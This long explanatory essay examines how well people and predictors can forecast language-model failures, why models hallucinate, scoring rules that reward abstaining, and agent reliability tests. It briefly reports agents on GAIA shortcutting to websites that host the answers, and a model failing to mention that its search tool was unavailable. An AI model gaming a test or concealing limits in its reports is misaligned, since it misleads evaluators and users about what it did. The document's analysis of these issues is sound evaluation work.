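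Vafa and colleagues then compared these beliefs with the actual results of eight models, using BERT to stand in for the respondents. GPT-4 matched people's expectations best, with a score of 0.569, for a user who relies on a model whenever it seems more likely right than wrong. For a user who insists on 99% confidence, GPT-4 scored lowest, at 0.379, and Alpaca, a much smaller model, scored highest, at 0.392. The researchers conclude that large models can give people false confidence where mistakes have serious consequences.

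But the gap between first and last place at the 99% level is very small. That score weights wrong answers 99 times as heavily as right ones, so it depends almost entirely on how much people doubt a model on the questions it gets wrong. People's estimated confidence on those questions averaged about 60% for all eight models. So the survey is better evidence that people don't know where any model will fail than that they misjudge strong models more than weak ones.

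The respondents saw only one answer before revising their estimate, while a regular user sees hundreds, but that experience may not help much. *PredictaBoard* (Pacchiardi, Voudouris and colleagues, 2025) cites an online forecasting challenge by Nicholas Carlini in which people did only slightly better than chance at predicting GPT-4's successes.

### Consultants on both sides of the boundary

An experiment at Boston Consulting Group measured what happens when professionals use a model on work it can't do well. Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues describe it in *Navigating the jagged technological frontier*, a 2023 working paper. The title refers to the uneven boundary between tasks that AI does easily and tasks that seem no harder but that it gets wrong. The 758 participants were about 7% of the firm's consultants at their level. The researchers measured their ordinary performance on a first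 task, then randomly assigned them to work without AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 and a short introduction to writing prompts.

Some consultants worked on an 18-part task inside the boundary, developing a new product and a plan for bringing it to market. Others analysed a business case that required them to combine figures from a spreadsheet with information from interviews. The researchers had designed the case so that GPT-4 would get it wrong. According to Business Data Solutions' summary of the paper, *Dell’Acqua et al. — Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (2026), consultants with GPT-4 completed 12.2% more of the parts of the product task, worked 25.1% faster and produced work of 40% higher quality. On the business case, 84.5% of the consultants without AI reached the right answer, compared with 60.0% and 70.6% in the two groups with GPT-4.

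Averaged over those two groups, GPT-4 raised the share of wrong answers from 15.5% to about 35%. Both tasks were recognisable consulting work, so a manager who had seen only the product task might well have given GPT-4 to everyone working on the business case, like the user in the calculus example who trusts the stronger model with everything.

The researchers designed this case so that GPT-4 would get it wrong, so the experiment does not show how often consultants run into such cases. The consultants also did not choose which tasks to use GPT-4 for, so the result measures the harm from using it on a task beyond its abilities, and only indirectly whether people can recognize such tasks. What models can do has also changed since then. The researchers ran the study when generative AI had been publicly available for less than a year (Harvard, 2026), although the journal *Organization Science*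 published it in March 2026. A current model might solve that business case easily, but a company would have to test it to find out, and the consultants' old experience with GPT-4 would help little.

### Rating questions by what they demand

Even if people can't predict which inputs a model will get wrong, a computer might be able to, using records of past successes and failures. The most ambitious attempt so far is *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025), the final version of which appeared in *Nature* in April 2026. Several researchers from the 2024 *Nature* study worked on it, including Lexin Zhou and José Hernández-Orallo.

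The method starts by scoring each question with 18 guides that the researchers wrote. Each guide covers one thing a question can demand, such as logical reasoning, attention, or knowledge of the natural sciences. Scores run from 0, which means the question doesn't need that ability, to 5 or above. A well-known psychological test, which asks where Sally will look for her marble after Anne secretly moves it, might score 4 for understanding other minds and 0 for quantitative reasoning. Two of the guides cover how unusual a question is and how much material it contains. A 19th rating records how hard it is to guess the answer, since a model can get a multiple-choice question right by luck.

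GPT-4o used the guides to rate 16,108 questions from 63 tasks in 20 published tests. Its ratings agreed closely with those of five people who rated a sample. The researchers then ran 15 language models on all the questions and calculated each model's ability on each scale. A model with an ability of 4 in logical reasoning answers about half the questions at level 4 correctly, so a safe limit on question difficulty would be lower than the model's ability score.

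Comparing a model's abilities with a question's demands gives an informal prediction of whether the model will answer correctly. A 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 had abilities of 4.5 in quantitative reasoning, 4.3 in logical reasoning and 4.2 in inductive reasoning. A typical question in GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, demands only 2, 1 and 0 in those abilities, and the model got 90.5% of GSM8K right. It got 13.3% on the hard part of OlymMATH, a set of olympiad problems with demands of around 4 and sometimes 5. The same comparison explains a less obvious result. The model scored slightly lower on GPQA, a science test, than on the easier part of OlymMATH because GPQA requires less reasoning but a lot of scientific knowledge.

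To make precise predictions, the researchers trained a statistical program on each question's 19 ratings and whether a given model had answered it correctly. The program then estimated the model's chance of answering new questions correctly. On new questions from familiar tasks, its AUROC averaged 0.84 across the 15 models, with more weight given to the more accurate ones. A language model trained to predict success from the text of each question did equally well. On new tasks, the program scored 0.81 and the language model 0.79. On new tests, the program's score fell to 0.75, and the language model's fell much further.

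*ADeLe*, Microsoft's account of a method its researchers helped develop, reports about 88% accuracy in predicting the results of models such as GPT-4o. That is a real achievement, but GPT-4o answered 71% of the study's questions correctly, so always predicting success for it would have been right 71% of the time.

The predictions were least robust for models that reason at length before answering, such as OpenAI's o1, and these models matter most to a company choosing a product today. On entirely new tests, the program's AUROC fell by 0.05 to 0.11 for these models, compared with 0.01 to 0.06 for the others. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues blame gaps in their data, because the 63 tasks don't cover every combination of demands and include few questions that the best models reliably get wrong. They expect broader data to make predictions on new tests as good as those on familiar ones, which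 is plausible but still a hypothesis. The current scales also leave out images, robots and spatial navigation.

Rewording is a harder problem for this approach. Two wordings of a request can make the same demands and so get the same prediction, even if the model answers one correctly and fails on the other. Better coverage of tasks would not fix this, although the program could still estimate how often such requests fail on average.

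*From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (2026) defines each level as the negative logarithm of the share of the world's population that would succeed, to make the levels easier to interpret. If the logarithm has base 10, a question that one person in 1,000 can answer is at level 3. This would help a buyer understand what a rating means, but the questions that are hardest for people may not be the hardest for models.

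### Predictions for coding agents and from inside the model

Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Psychometrics*, applied similar ideas to coding agents, which work through a software task in many steps. They borrowed a formula from the design of school examinations. If θ is an agent's ability and β a task's difficulty, the chance of success is

P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − β))

An agent whose ability equals a task's difficulty, β, has a 50% chance of solving it, and an agent two units above that has an 88% chance. Researchers usually estimate β by having many agents attempt the task. Ge and colleagues instead estimated it from the task's description, the surrounding code, the tests and a correct solution. On new tasks from familiar benchmarks, their best predictors reached AUROCs of 0.76 to 0.84 across benchmarks. On two benchmarks that were new to the predictor, the best results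 were 0.70 and 0.74, compared with 0.91 for a predictor with access to all the results. They advise treating these predictions as a "coarse first estimate".

A customer's request doesn't include a correct solution. When Ge and colleagues had a language model rate tasks from their descriptions alone, the AUROCs on familiar tests ranged from 0.71 to 0.79. The method also can't make predictions for a language model missing from the earlier results, so it can't be used on the day a new model comes out.

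Another approach is to predict errors from the model's internal activity before it starts to answer. Lugoloobi and colleagues trained a simple program to do this, and it predicted the model's failures better than the students' difficulty scores did. But when GPT-OSS-20B switched from little reasoning to a lot, its accuracy on mathematics problems rose from 86.6% to 92.0%, while the AUROC of the predictions fell from 0.78 to 0.64, meaning the remaining errors were harder to predict. A more flexible program reached 0.76, so at least some of the predictive information remained. Companies that rent a model through an API usually can't see its internal activity, so they would need the developer to provide such predictions.

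### How much of a map exists

A product could use any of these predictors to turn away requests that are likely to fail. Pacchiardi and colleagues paired 41 language models with 12 predictors that estimated the chance of success from the text of a question. For each pair, they calculated the share of questions a product could accept while keeping its accuracy on those questions above a chosen level. The best model answered 75% of the questions correctly without any filtering. With a required accuracy of 80%, the best pairs could accept a large share. At 90% the share dropped sharply, and above 95% it was close to zero for every predictor. The predictors were basic, most of them little better than guessing, and the models are now old.

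Even with the better predictors of 2026, a company might have to turn away most requests to make errors rare. Suppose a model gets 10% of requests wrong and the company wants no more than 1% of its answers to be wrong. Suppose also that the predictor's scores for right and wrong answers follow two bell curves of equal width. With an AUROC of 0.84, as on familiar tasks, the company could accept about 28% of requests. With an AUROC of 0.75, as on new tests, it could accept about 4%. If it used the weaker predictor to turn away only the fifth of requests that looked most likely to fail, the error rate would fall from 10% to about 6%.

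Predictors are much better at estimating how often a model will fail on a group of questions than at identifying which answers will be wrong. On entirely new tests, the success rates that Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues predicted differed from the actual rates by about four percentage points on average. Such estimates could show the makers of the recipe app that the model is unreliable on home canning, but not which dinner recipe will be wrong.

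Developers of a narrow product can build a map of this kind if they have thousands of graded examples of what their customers ask. A predictor trained on those examples should work about as well as the published ones do on familiar tasks. When the developers switch to a new model, the ratings of the questions remain valid, but they have to run the new model on the questions and retrain the predictor. Developers of a general assistant can map the requests they see often. For unfamiliar kinds of requests they have only the weaker predictions, and the supporters of holding back are right that nobody can yet say in advance which of those answers will be wrong.

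## Why models state falsehoods with confidence, and whether they can hold back

If a model declined the questions it was likely to get wrong, a product's developers would not need to know in advance where it fails. Language models can produce the words "I don't know", and some now do so often, but two things in their development make them likelier to answer anyway. They learn from text in which people mostly state facts and seldom admit ignorance, and developers then compare them on tests that give no credit for "I don't know".

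In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) give the best-known account of why models state falsehoods with confidence and whether they can hold back. They asked DeepSeek-V3, a large Chinese model, for the birthday of Adam Kalai, the lead author, and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of them wrong, as his birthday is in the autumn.

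### Facts that appear only once

In pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, a program adjusts the model until it predicts a huge collection of text well. Kalai and colleagues prove that this stage leads to errors even if every sentence in the collection is true. A model can spell words it has rarely seen because spelling follows patterns, but it can't work out one person's birthday from other people's birthdays, however many it has learned.

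To estimate how many such facts are missing from a model's training data, they use Good–Turing estimation, an idea of Alan Turing's that the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953. Suppose a collection of text mentions birthdays 1,000 times. Einstein's comes up often, but 200 of the mentions are of people whose birthday appears only once, perhaps in an obituary. If one mention is removed at random and treated as the next to arrive, there is a 20% chance that it is one of those 200 and therefore does not appear among the other 999. So the chance that the next birthday after all 1,000 will be new to the collection is also about 20%.

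A model that always answers has to guess in those cases, and with 365 possible dates it will nearly always be wrong. Its error rate on birthdays is therefore at least about 20%. The 200 birthdays that appear once indicate how many others are missing. The model won't necessarily get those 200 wrong, since it may have memorised them.

The exact result has some correction terms. Let s be the share of training examples whose fact appears only once, m the number of possible wrong answers to each question, and N the number of training examples. With a probability of at least 99%,

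error rate ≥ s − 2/m − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

For birthdays, m is 364. With s at 20% and a billion examples, the second and third terms are about half a percentage point each, which leaves a floor of 19% minus δ. The last term, δ, measures a mismatch between the model's probabilities and the training text. Pretraining keeps δ small, because if the mismatch were large, scaling some of the probabilities up or down would improve the model's predictions.

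A model that answered "I don't know" to everything would make no errors, but it would imitate the training text badly, so its δ would be large. The floor on errors applies to models that imitate well. Adding more admissions of ignorance to the training text would not remove it.

Other errors come from a model's design. Asked ten times to count the Ds in "DEEPSEEK", DeepSeek-V3 answered "2" or "3" each time. It receives the word as tokens such as D, EEP, SEE and K rather than as individual letters. DeepSeek-R1, a model that reasons at length before it answers, spelled the word out and correctly found one. Better models can eliminate this kind of error, but reasoning can't supply a birthday that was missing from the training text.

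A more general theorem covers both kinds. It uses a quiz in which half the statements are true and half are random falsehoods. A statement is classified as true if the model gives it more than a certain probability. The share of falsehoods the model generates is at least about twice its error rate on the quiz, again with correction terms. If it misclassifies 5% of the statements, about 10% or more of what it generates will be false.

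Invented references fit the theory less well. Other texts usually mention a published article several times, on its author's web page or in later articles, so few references should appear only once. Yet invented references are among the most notorious hallucinations. Kalai and colleagues suggest that a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database does. That is plausible, but it would mean the Good–Turing floor accounts for only some of the errors a research assistant would make.

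### Why tests reward guessing

After pretraining, developers train the model further to follow instructions and avoid falsehoods. This helps a good deal, but most of the tests they use to compare models give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or an "I don't know". A guess with any chance of being right therefore scores higher on average than abstaining.

Suppose a model knows the answers to 60 of 100 questions and has a one in four chance of guessing each of the others correctly. If it abstains on those 40, it scores 60 and makes no errors. If it guesses, it scores about 70 but makes about 30 errors, so a developer who chooses by score will choose the version that guesses.

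Kalai and colleagues examined ten influential tests and found that nine gave no credit for abstaining, while the tenth, WildBench, gave partial credit. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), the version of their work published in *Nature*, gives a real example. On SimpleQA, a test of 4,326 short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini scored slightly higher than the newer GPT-5-mini. But o4-mini answered almost everything and got more than three quarters of the questions wrong, while GPT-5-mini often abstained and made far fewer errors.

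Human ratings are another incentive besides test scores. In one common form of post-training, people rate a model's answers and the model learns to produce the kind they rate highly. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) argues that this rewards confident answers whether or not they are correct. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) adds that raters prefer answers that agree with them. Improving how tests are scored would not remove these incentives.

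### A penalty for wrong answers

The remedy that Kalai and colleagues propose is to tell the model to answer only if its confidence is above some threshold t, and to grade it accordingly. A right answer earns one point, "I don't know" earns zero, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points. A guess with probability p of being right then earns on average

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

which is above zero exactly when p is greater than t. At t = 0.75 the penalty is 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. (The 2025 preprint misprints it as 2.) A guess that is 50% likely to be right earns 0.5 − 0.5 × 3 = −1 point on average, so the model should abstain. At 75% the average is zero, and at 90% it is 0.6 points. Some school examinations have long worked this way, including India's JEE and earlier versions of the American SAT.

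A company can work out the threshold t for a narrow product from the value of a right answer and the average cost of a wrong one. In the earlier example, a right answer was worth $2, a missed error cost $100 and users caught 90% of errors. A wrong answer therefore costs $10 on average, five times the value of a right one, and a penalty of 5 corresponds to a t of 83%. If users catch only half of the errors, t rises to 96%.

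Penalties for wrong answers are an old idea in this field too. Kalai and colleagues add that each question should state the penalty, and that the best-known tests should adopt such penalties, since developers pay much less attention to specialised tests of hallucination. In the *Nature* paper, they tried a simple way to reduce errors on SimpleQA. The model answered each question twice, judged whether the answers agreed, and abstained if they didn't. The wrong-answer figures below are each model's accuracy minus its net score, which is the share right minus the share wrong.

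| Model | Right, normally | Wrong, normally | Right, with the check | Wrong, with the check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 61% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 42% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 36% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 34% | 20% |

The check removed about two thirds of the wrong answers for three of the models and a third for Claude. It also lowered every model's accuracy, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it. When the questions included the grading rules, the check improved the scores at every penalty. Scores improved even with no penalty, in which case the model picked the better of its two answers instead of abstaining.

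In the same experiment, the four models held back poorly on their own. Raising the stated penalty made them abstain more, but at penalties of 3 and 9 points, all four scored below zero without the check, worse than if they had answered "I don't know" to every question.

### Objections

*Incentives or Ontology?* (2025) rejects the idea that models guess because they are rewarded for guessing. It argues that a student who bluffs could have left the answer blank, whereas a language model can only generate text and so never chooses between answering and holding back. The premise that a model can only generate text is fair, but "I don't know" is also text, and training can make it more or less likely. The incentive explanation requires only that, and the fact that models abstain more often as the stated penalty rises is evidence for it.

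A better objection is that nobody has shown how much of the problem grading causes. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) points out that Kalai and colleagues name two causes, missing knowledge and the reward for answering, but do not separate them by experiment. It tries to separate them by comparing questions about obscure but real works with unanswerable ones. The model is about equally unable to produce a correct reference in both cases, but the honest answer differs. The SimpleQA experiment does not settle the question either. It shows that a different scoring rule would favour a more careful method, but nobody trained a model under that rule to see whether it hallucinated less.

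Another problem is what the theory counts as a fact. *Innovation* (2026) examines the earlier framework by Kalai and Santosh Vempala that produced the Good–Turing result. In that framework, a statement is a fact if it belongs to the source of the training documents. By this definition, a model trained on Wikipedia hallucinates whenever it produces a statement absent from Wikipedia, even a true one, but not when it repeats one of Wikipedia's mistakes. The 2025 version avoids this problem by assuming that the training text has no errors. Real training text has many, and Kalai and colleagues expect these to push error rates above the theory's floor.

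Some researchers think hallucination is unavoidable. *The System Hallucination Scale* describes a proof by Xu and colleagues (2024) that no language model can match a computable standard of truth on every possible input. Kalai and colleagues reply that a program with a database of answers and a calculator never hallucinates if it says "I don't know" to everything else. Both can be right, because the proof counts "I don't know" as a failure to match the correct answer. The proof rules out a model that answers every question correctly, but hardly anyone expects that of a product. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* also says that accuracy will never reach 100%, because some questions have no available answer, but that models can abstain on those.

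### Calibration and discrimination

A model can abstain sensibly only if something indicates which of its answers are doubtful. Confidence scores can do this, but they can be good or bad in two separate ways. Calibration is how closely stated confidence matches results. If a model is well calibrated, about 80% of the answers it gives at 80% confidence are right. Discrimination is how well the scores rank right answers above wrong ones.

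Suppose three models each answer the same 100 questions and get 80 right. Model A assigns 80% confidence to every answer. Models B and C each assign higher confidence to 80 answers, of which 76 are right, and lower confidence to the other 20, of which 4 are right.

| | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence on the group of 80 | 80% | 95% | 99% |
| Confidence on the group of 20 | 80% | 20% | 90% |
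| Calibrated? | Yes | Yes | No |
| AUROC | 0.5 | 0.875 | 0.875 |
| Answers given at a threshold of 75% | 100 | 80 | 100 |
| Wrong answers given | 20 | 4 | 20 |
| Score with a penalty of 3 | 20 | 64 | 20 |

Model A is perfectly calibrated, but its scores are useless for deciding when to abstain. Whatever threshold the company sets, the product answers either everything or nothing. With Model B's scores, the product can withhold 20 answers, of which 16 are wrong and four are right.

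Model C is overconfident, so a threshold of 75% lets every answer through. But its scores rank the answers as well as B's do. A company that tests it on graded examples will see that answers scored "90%" are right only a fifth of the time, and can raise the threshold to 95%. The product will then behave exactly like one built on B. Companies can often correct poor calibration this way, but no threshold can make A's scores separate right answers from wrong ones.

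Models carry some information about their own errors. *The System Hallucination Scale* cites work by Kadavath and colleagues (2022), who found that larger models were reasonably calibrated on multiple-choice and true-or-false questions and could evaluate their own answers to some extent. Post-training can make calibration worse. In OpenAI data that Kalai and colleagues reprint, GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after pretraining but less so after reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its answers.

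Comparing a model's repeated answers is another way to tell right answers from wrong ones, and even companies that rent a model can use it. The SimpleQA check removed about 30 of GPT-5's 44 wrong answers per 100 questions but only 7 of its 49 right ones. It would probably have caught the three different birthdays that DeepSeek-V3 gave for Kalai. It works much less well on popular misconceptions, which a model may repeat every time. It also multiplies the computing cost, since the model has to answer twice and then compare the answers.

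### Error rates since GPT-3

TruthfulQA, by Stephanie Lin, Jacob Hilton and Owain Evans, was an early test of whether models tell the truth. It has 817 questions, such as what happens if you crack your knuckles a lot, that some people get wrong because of a false belief or superstition. The best version of GPT-3 answered 58% of them truthfully, compared with 94% for people. Larger models generally did worse because they were better at reproducing what people write, including the mistakes.

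OpenAI has since published error rates for questions from ordinary users. When it released GPT-5 in August 2025, OpenAI compared four models on ChatGPT traffic, with web browsing turned on:

| Model | Claims that were incorrect | Responses with a major error | Correct claims per response |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 12.7% | 22.0% | 7.7 |
| GPT-5 thinking | 4.5% | 4.8% | 7.2 |
| GPT-4o | 12.9% | 20.6% | 6.8 |
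| GPT-5 main | 9.6% | 11.6% | 5.9 |

GPT-5 thinking, which reasons before it answers as o3 did, made major errors in less than a quarter as many responses as o3. GPT-5 main, the faster version, made them at a little over half GPT-4o's rate. Both new models made slightly fewer correct claims per response, so part of the improvement may come from saying less, but the difference is far too small to explain most of it. Even with web access, the better model made a major error in about one response in 21. Searching can supply a fact missing from the training text, but a model may still guess when the search finds nothing.

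Progress after that was uneven. According to Aigazine, OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.2, the company's report on its tests of the model, gives major-error rates of 7.3% for GPT-5 thinking, 8.8% for GPT-5.1 thinking and 5.8% for GPT-5.2 thinking. GPT-5 thinking's rate was 4.8% in the earlier comparison, so the rates are comparable only within each set of results.

An AI model with web access graded the answers for the GPT-5.2 card. Such a grader can check thousands of responses, but it also makes mistakes, and these matter more as the error rate being measured falls. If 3% of responses contain a major error, and the grader catches them all but also wrongly flags 3% of the other responses, the measured rate will be almost 6%. If the grader misses errors, the measured rate can be too low. Comparisons between models are more reliable than the absolute rates if the grader makes mistakes at similar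 rates for each model.

OpenAI's newest system cards report a different test, which reruns conversations where users had flagged a factual error by an earlier model. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol made slightly fewer errors than GPT-5.5 and was significantly less likely to repeat the flagged error. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra made substantially fewer errors than GPT-5.6 Sol, with the largest gains when the model had little time to reason.

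These results show improvement on difficult cases, but OpenAI warns that the error rates in this test are much higher than in normal use, so a buyer can't use them to estimate how often the product is wrong. The test also contains only errors that a user noticed and reported. A model could improve on those while its less obvious errors stayed just as common.

The cards also contain some evidence on whether models can hold back. For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI took past ChatGPT conversations, had the model write a new final reply to each, and used an automatic judge to label the results. From these labels, OpenAI forecast 10% fewer cases of concealed uncertainty than with GPT-5.5. In another test, GPT-6 Astra was given a task that would normally need a web search, but the search tool was unavailable. At maximum reasoning effort, GPT-5.6 Sol failed to mention this in its final answer ten times as often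 as Astra did.

### A test that counts silence

Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) at Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, introduced a benchmark in *AA-Omniscience* that penalizes wrong answers but not admissions of ignorance. Its main score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. The original version had 6,000 difficult factual questions on 42 topics in areas such as law, health and software engineering. At the launch in November 2025, Artificial Analysis (2025) reported that even the best models scored only slightly above zero, meaning they gave barely more right answers than wrong ones.

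The benchmark also reports a "hallucination rate", which is easy to misread. It is the share of the questions a model did not answer correctly on which it gave a wrong answer, instead of abstaining or answering in part:

hallucination rate = wrong / (wrong + partial + not attempted)

The hallucination rate measures how well a model holds back when it doesn't know the answer, so it has to be read together with accuracy. A model that gets 95% of questions right and guesses at the rest can have a hallucination rate of 100%, even though it is wrong on only 5% of all questions, while a model that abstains on everything has a rate of zero.

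The lowest hallucination rate on the benchmark in April 2026 was 17%, for Grok 4.20, according to Artificial Analysis. On the current version, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the lowest is 4%, for Gemini 4 Argon. In October, the company removed questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' main scores. That should affect the hallucination rate less, since it counts only questions a model fails to answer correctly. So the best models at holding back have probably become much better at it within a year.

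The most knowledgeable model, Claude Fable 5.1, is not among them. It has the highest accuracy, 68%, but its main score is 46 because it answers 22% of the questions wrongly. Those wrong answers make up about 70% of the questions it doesn't get right, which is its hallucination rate. Gemini 4 Carbon has the highest main score, 54, and a hallucination rate of 11%, which implies about 59% right and 5% wrong. The benchmark's summary does not give an accuracy for Gemini 4 Argon, so the last row of the table assumes a model with Argon's 4% hallucination rate and an accuracy of 50%.

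| | Right | Wrong | Silent or partial | Score with a penalty of 1 | Score with a penalty of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | 22% | 10% | 46 | 2 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 59% | 5% | 37% | 54 | 45 |
| Model with 50% accuracy and a 4% rate | 50% | 2% | 48% | 48 | 44 |

The better model for a product depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. Compared with the cautious model in the last row, Fable gives 18 more right answers per 100 questions and 20 more wrong ones. Fable is therefore the better choice only if the harm from a wrong answer is less than about 90% of the benefit from a right one. That may be the case for a tool that suggests café names, or a quiz-night assistant whose users enjoy arguing with it. A service that answers questions about drug interactions is unlikely to meet that condition, and the cautious model would be far better there even though it leaves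 almost half the questions unanswered.

The benchmark doesn't measure the drawbacks of abstaining. Someone who keeps reading "I don't know" may switch to a product that always answers, and get more wrong answers. But the benchmark's questions are deliberately hard, so the same model would abstain much less often on what most people ask, and a product can follow an abstention with a web search or a referral to a person.

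For a general assistant, the right threshold depends on the question, because a wrong guess about a lift's weight limit might do harm and one about a crossword clue would not. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that users rarely state how confident they want the model to be, so the model would have to infer the stakes from the question. They suggest that tests could measure this ability by giving each question its own undisclosed penalty for a wrong answer, though somebody would first have to decide how bad each mistake is.

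## Whether more capable models are more dependable

More capable models fail less often, and on most measures they behave somewhat more dependably. Recent models break fewer rules and overstate their confidence less, but they still get different results when they repeat a task, and they are often poor at identifying which of their attempts failed. The most detailed evidence comes from a group at Princeton University that tests AI agents.

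### Two agents that succeed 90% of the time

An average success rate doesn't show how failures are distributed. Suppose an airline tests two agents on the same 100 requests, and each succeeds 90% of the time. The first always fails on the same ten requests, all of which involve travel vouchers. The second has a 10% chance of failing each time it handles any request.

| | Always fails the same tenth | Fails at random |
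|---|---|---|
| Success on a single run | 90% | 90% |
| Requests handled correctly twice in a row | 90% | 81% |
| Requests handled correctly eight times in a row | 90% | 43% |

The last figure is 0.9⁸. After a few runs, the airline knows that the first agent fails on vouchers, so it can safely send those requests to its staff and leave the rest to the agent. It can't do this with the second agent, because every request has a 10% chance of going wrong, even one that went well yesterday. The first agent's advantage depends on its failures having something recognisable in common. If it failed on ten unrelated requests, the airline could not tell which new requests to send to staff.

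Random failures are easier to fix by repetition. If the second agent's attempts are independent, the airline can run it three times and take the majority answer, which raises the success rate to 97%, or to 99% with five attempts. Repetition does not help the first agent. The airline has to take the vote before the agent acts, because otherwise it could issue the same refund three times.

Researchers write the chance of succeeding on every one of k runs as pass^k, and the chance of succeeding at least once in k runs as pass@k. *AI's Reliability Gap*, an essay that collects recent repeated-run tests, reports that GPT-5.5 completed about 37% of tasks on a single run of τ-bench Banking, a customer-service test, and about 21% in all four of four runs. The second figure would have been about 2% if every task had been equally likely to fail on each run, and 37% if the same tasks had failed every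 time. So GPT-5.5 could do a fair number of the tasks every time, and its results on others varied.

The essay's figures for TaxBench, a test of tax work, are odd. GPT-5.5 Pro scored about 78% on a single run and 29% when it had to succeed five times in a row. 0.78⁵ is about 29%, which is the lowest five-run score that a 78% success rate allows. Either the model had the same chance of success on every task, which is unlikely in a test that mixes tax knowledge with calculations, or somebody computed the 29% from the 78% instead of measuring it.

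### Four dimensions of reliability

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) divides reliability into consistency, robustness, predictability and safety. The researchers found that these four properties recur in the standards for aviation, nuclear power and other dangerous industries. Their scores run from 0 to 1, and higher is better.

Consistency is whether an agent does the same thing when it repeats a task under the same conditions. If p is the share of runs in which it succeeds at a given task, then

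outcome consistency = average over all tasks of (2p − 1)²

A task the agent always completes or always fails scores 1, and one it completes half the time scores 0. The full consistency score also covers whether the agent takes similar actions in a similar order and uses similar amounts of time and money. An agent that costs $1 per run on average, with a standard deviation of 50 cents, scores e^−0.5, or 0.61, on cost.

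Robustness is whether performance holds up when something changes that shouldn't matter, such as the wording of a request or the format of a date. It is a ratio, capped at 1:

robustness = accuracy under changed conditions / accuracy under normal conditions

An agent whose success rate drops from 80% to 60% when users reword their requests scores 0.75. An agent that succeeds 20% of the time either way scores 1, even though it fails too often to be useful.

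Predictability is whether the agent's confidence matches its results. After each task, the agent states a confidence c between 0 and 1, and the outcome y is 1 for success and 0 for failure:

predictability = 1 − average of (c − y)²

This formula, based on the Brier score, rewards both calibration and discrimination, which the paper also reports separately. Safety, in the paper's narrow sense, covers how often an agent breaks a rule and how much harm that does:

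safety = 1 − (share of runs with a violation) × (average severity of those violations)

The severity weights are 0.25 for low, 0.5 for medium and 1 for high, so an agent that commits a medium violation in one run out of ten scores 0.95 for safety. The overall reliability score is the average of the other three dimensions. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out because an average would hide rare disasters, as when an agent behaves well 99% of the time and does catastrophic damage in the remaining 1%.

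### How the Princeton group tested agents

The February 2026 preprint covered 14 models. The final version, for a machine-learning conference that summer, covers 15, all from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic. They range from Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-4 Turbo, released in early 2024, to GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, released in April and May 2026.

The agents worked on two sets of tasks. GAIA has 165 questions that require a general assistant to browse the web, read files and combine what it finds. People typically get more than 90% of them right. In τ-bench, the agent handles requests from a simulated airline customer and can change bookings or issue refunds in a database. The group used only 26 of the 50 airline tasks. According to Princeton's *Benchmark* page for τ-bench, the others had faults, such as answer keys that were wrong or required the agent to cancel flights against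 the airline's policy.

According to the paper, each agent attempted every task five times, at temperature 0 where the model allowed it. GPT-4o wrote five new versions of each request in the style of a hurried user. One version reworded a question about the capital of the country with the Eiffel Tower as "need the population of the capital city where eiffel tower is... latest census pls". The researchers also changed date formats and the names of data fields, and made the agents' tools fail at random with errors such as timeouts.

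The final version also fixed a problem with GAIA. Some agents could reach the answers, which were in a file they could open and on public websites. Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, which publishes the results, describes many cases of agents going straight to a website with a copy of the answers. Earlier GAIA scores may therefore have been too high. The group removed the answers from the file and blocked common sites that host the test.

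### What the tests found

The tracker lists scores for each agent, averaged over the two tests. Sorting the 15 agents by accuracy and averaging them in groups of five gives:

| | Five most accurate | Middle five | Five least accurate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 77% | 56% | 33% |
| Overall reliability | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.73 |
| Outcome consistency | 0.81 | 0.67 | 0.71 |
| Robustness to rewording | 0.89 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
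| Calibration | 0.86 | 0.72 | 0.54 |
| Discrimination (AUROC) | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.60 |
| Runs without a violation | 97% | 93% | 85% |

Rabanser and colleagues conclude that two years of rapid gains in capability have brought only small improvements in reliability. Still, more accurate agents tend to be more reliable. Across the 15 agents, the correlation between accuracy and overall reliability is about 0.92, so a buyer who knew only the accuracy scores could rank the agents by reliability fairly well. The link is weakest among the six most accurate agents, which range from 67% to 80% in accuracy but all have reliability scores between 0.84 and 0.87.

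About 70% of the reliability gap between the top and bottom groups comes from predictability, but this gain may be less impressive than it looks. Suppose an agent reports 85% confidence on every task. If it succeeds 33% of the time, it is badly overconfident, with a calibration score of 0.48. If a new version succeeds 77% of the time, the score rises to 0.92, even though its confidence still doesn't distinguish successes from failures. The table shows a similar pattern. This can't be the whole explanation, since Claude Opus 4.7 was consistently underconfident on GAIA.

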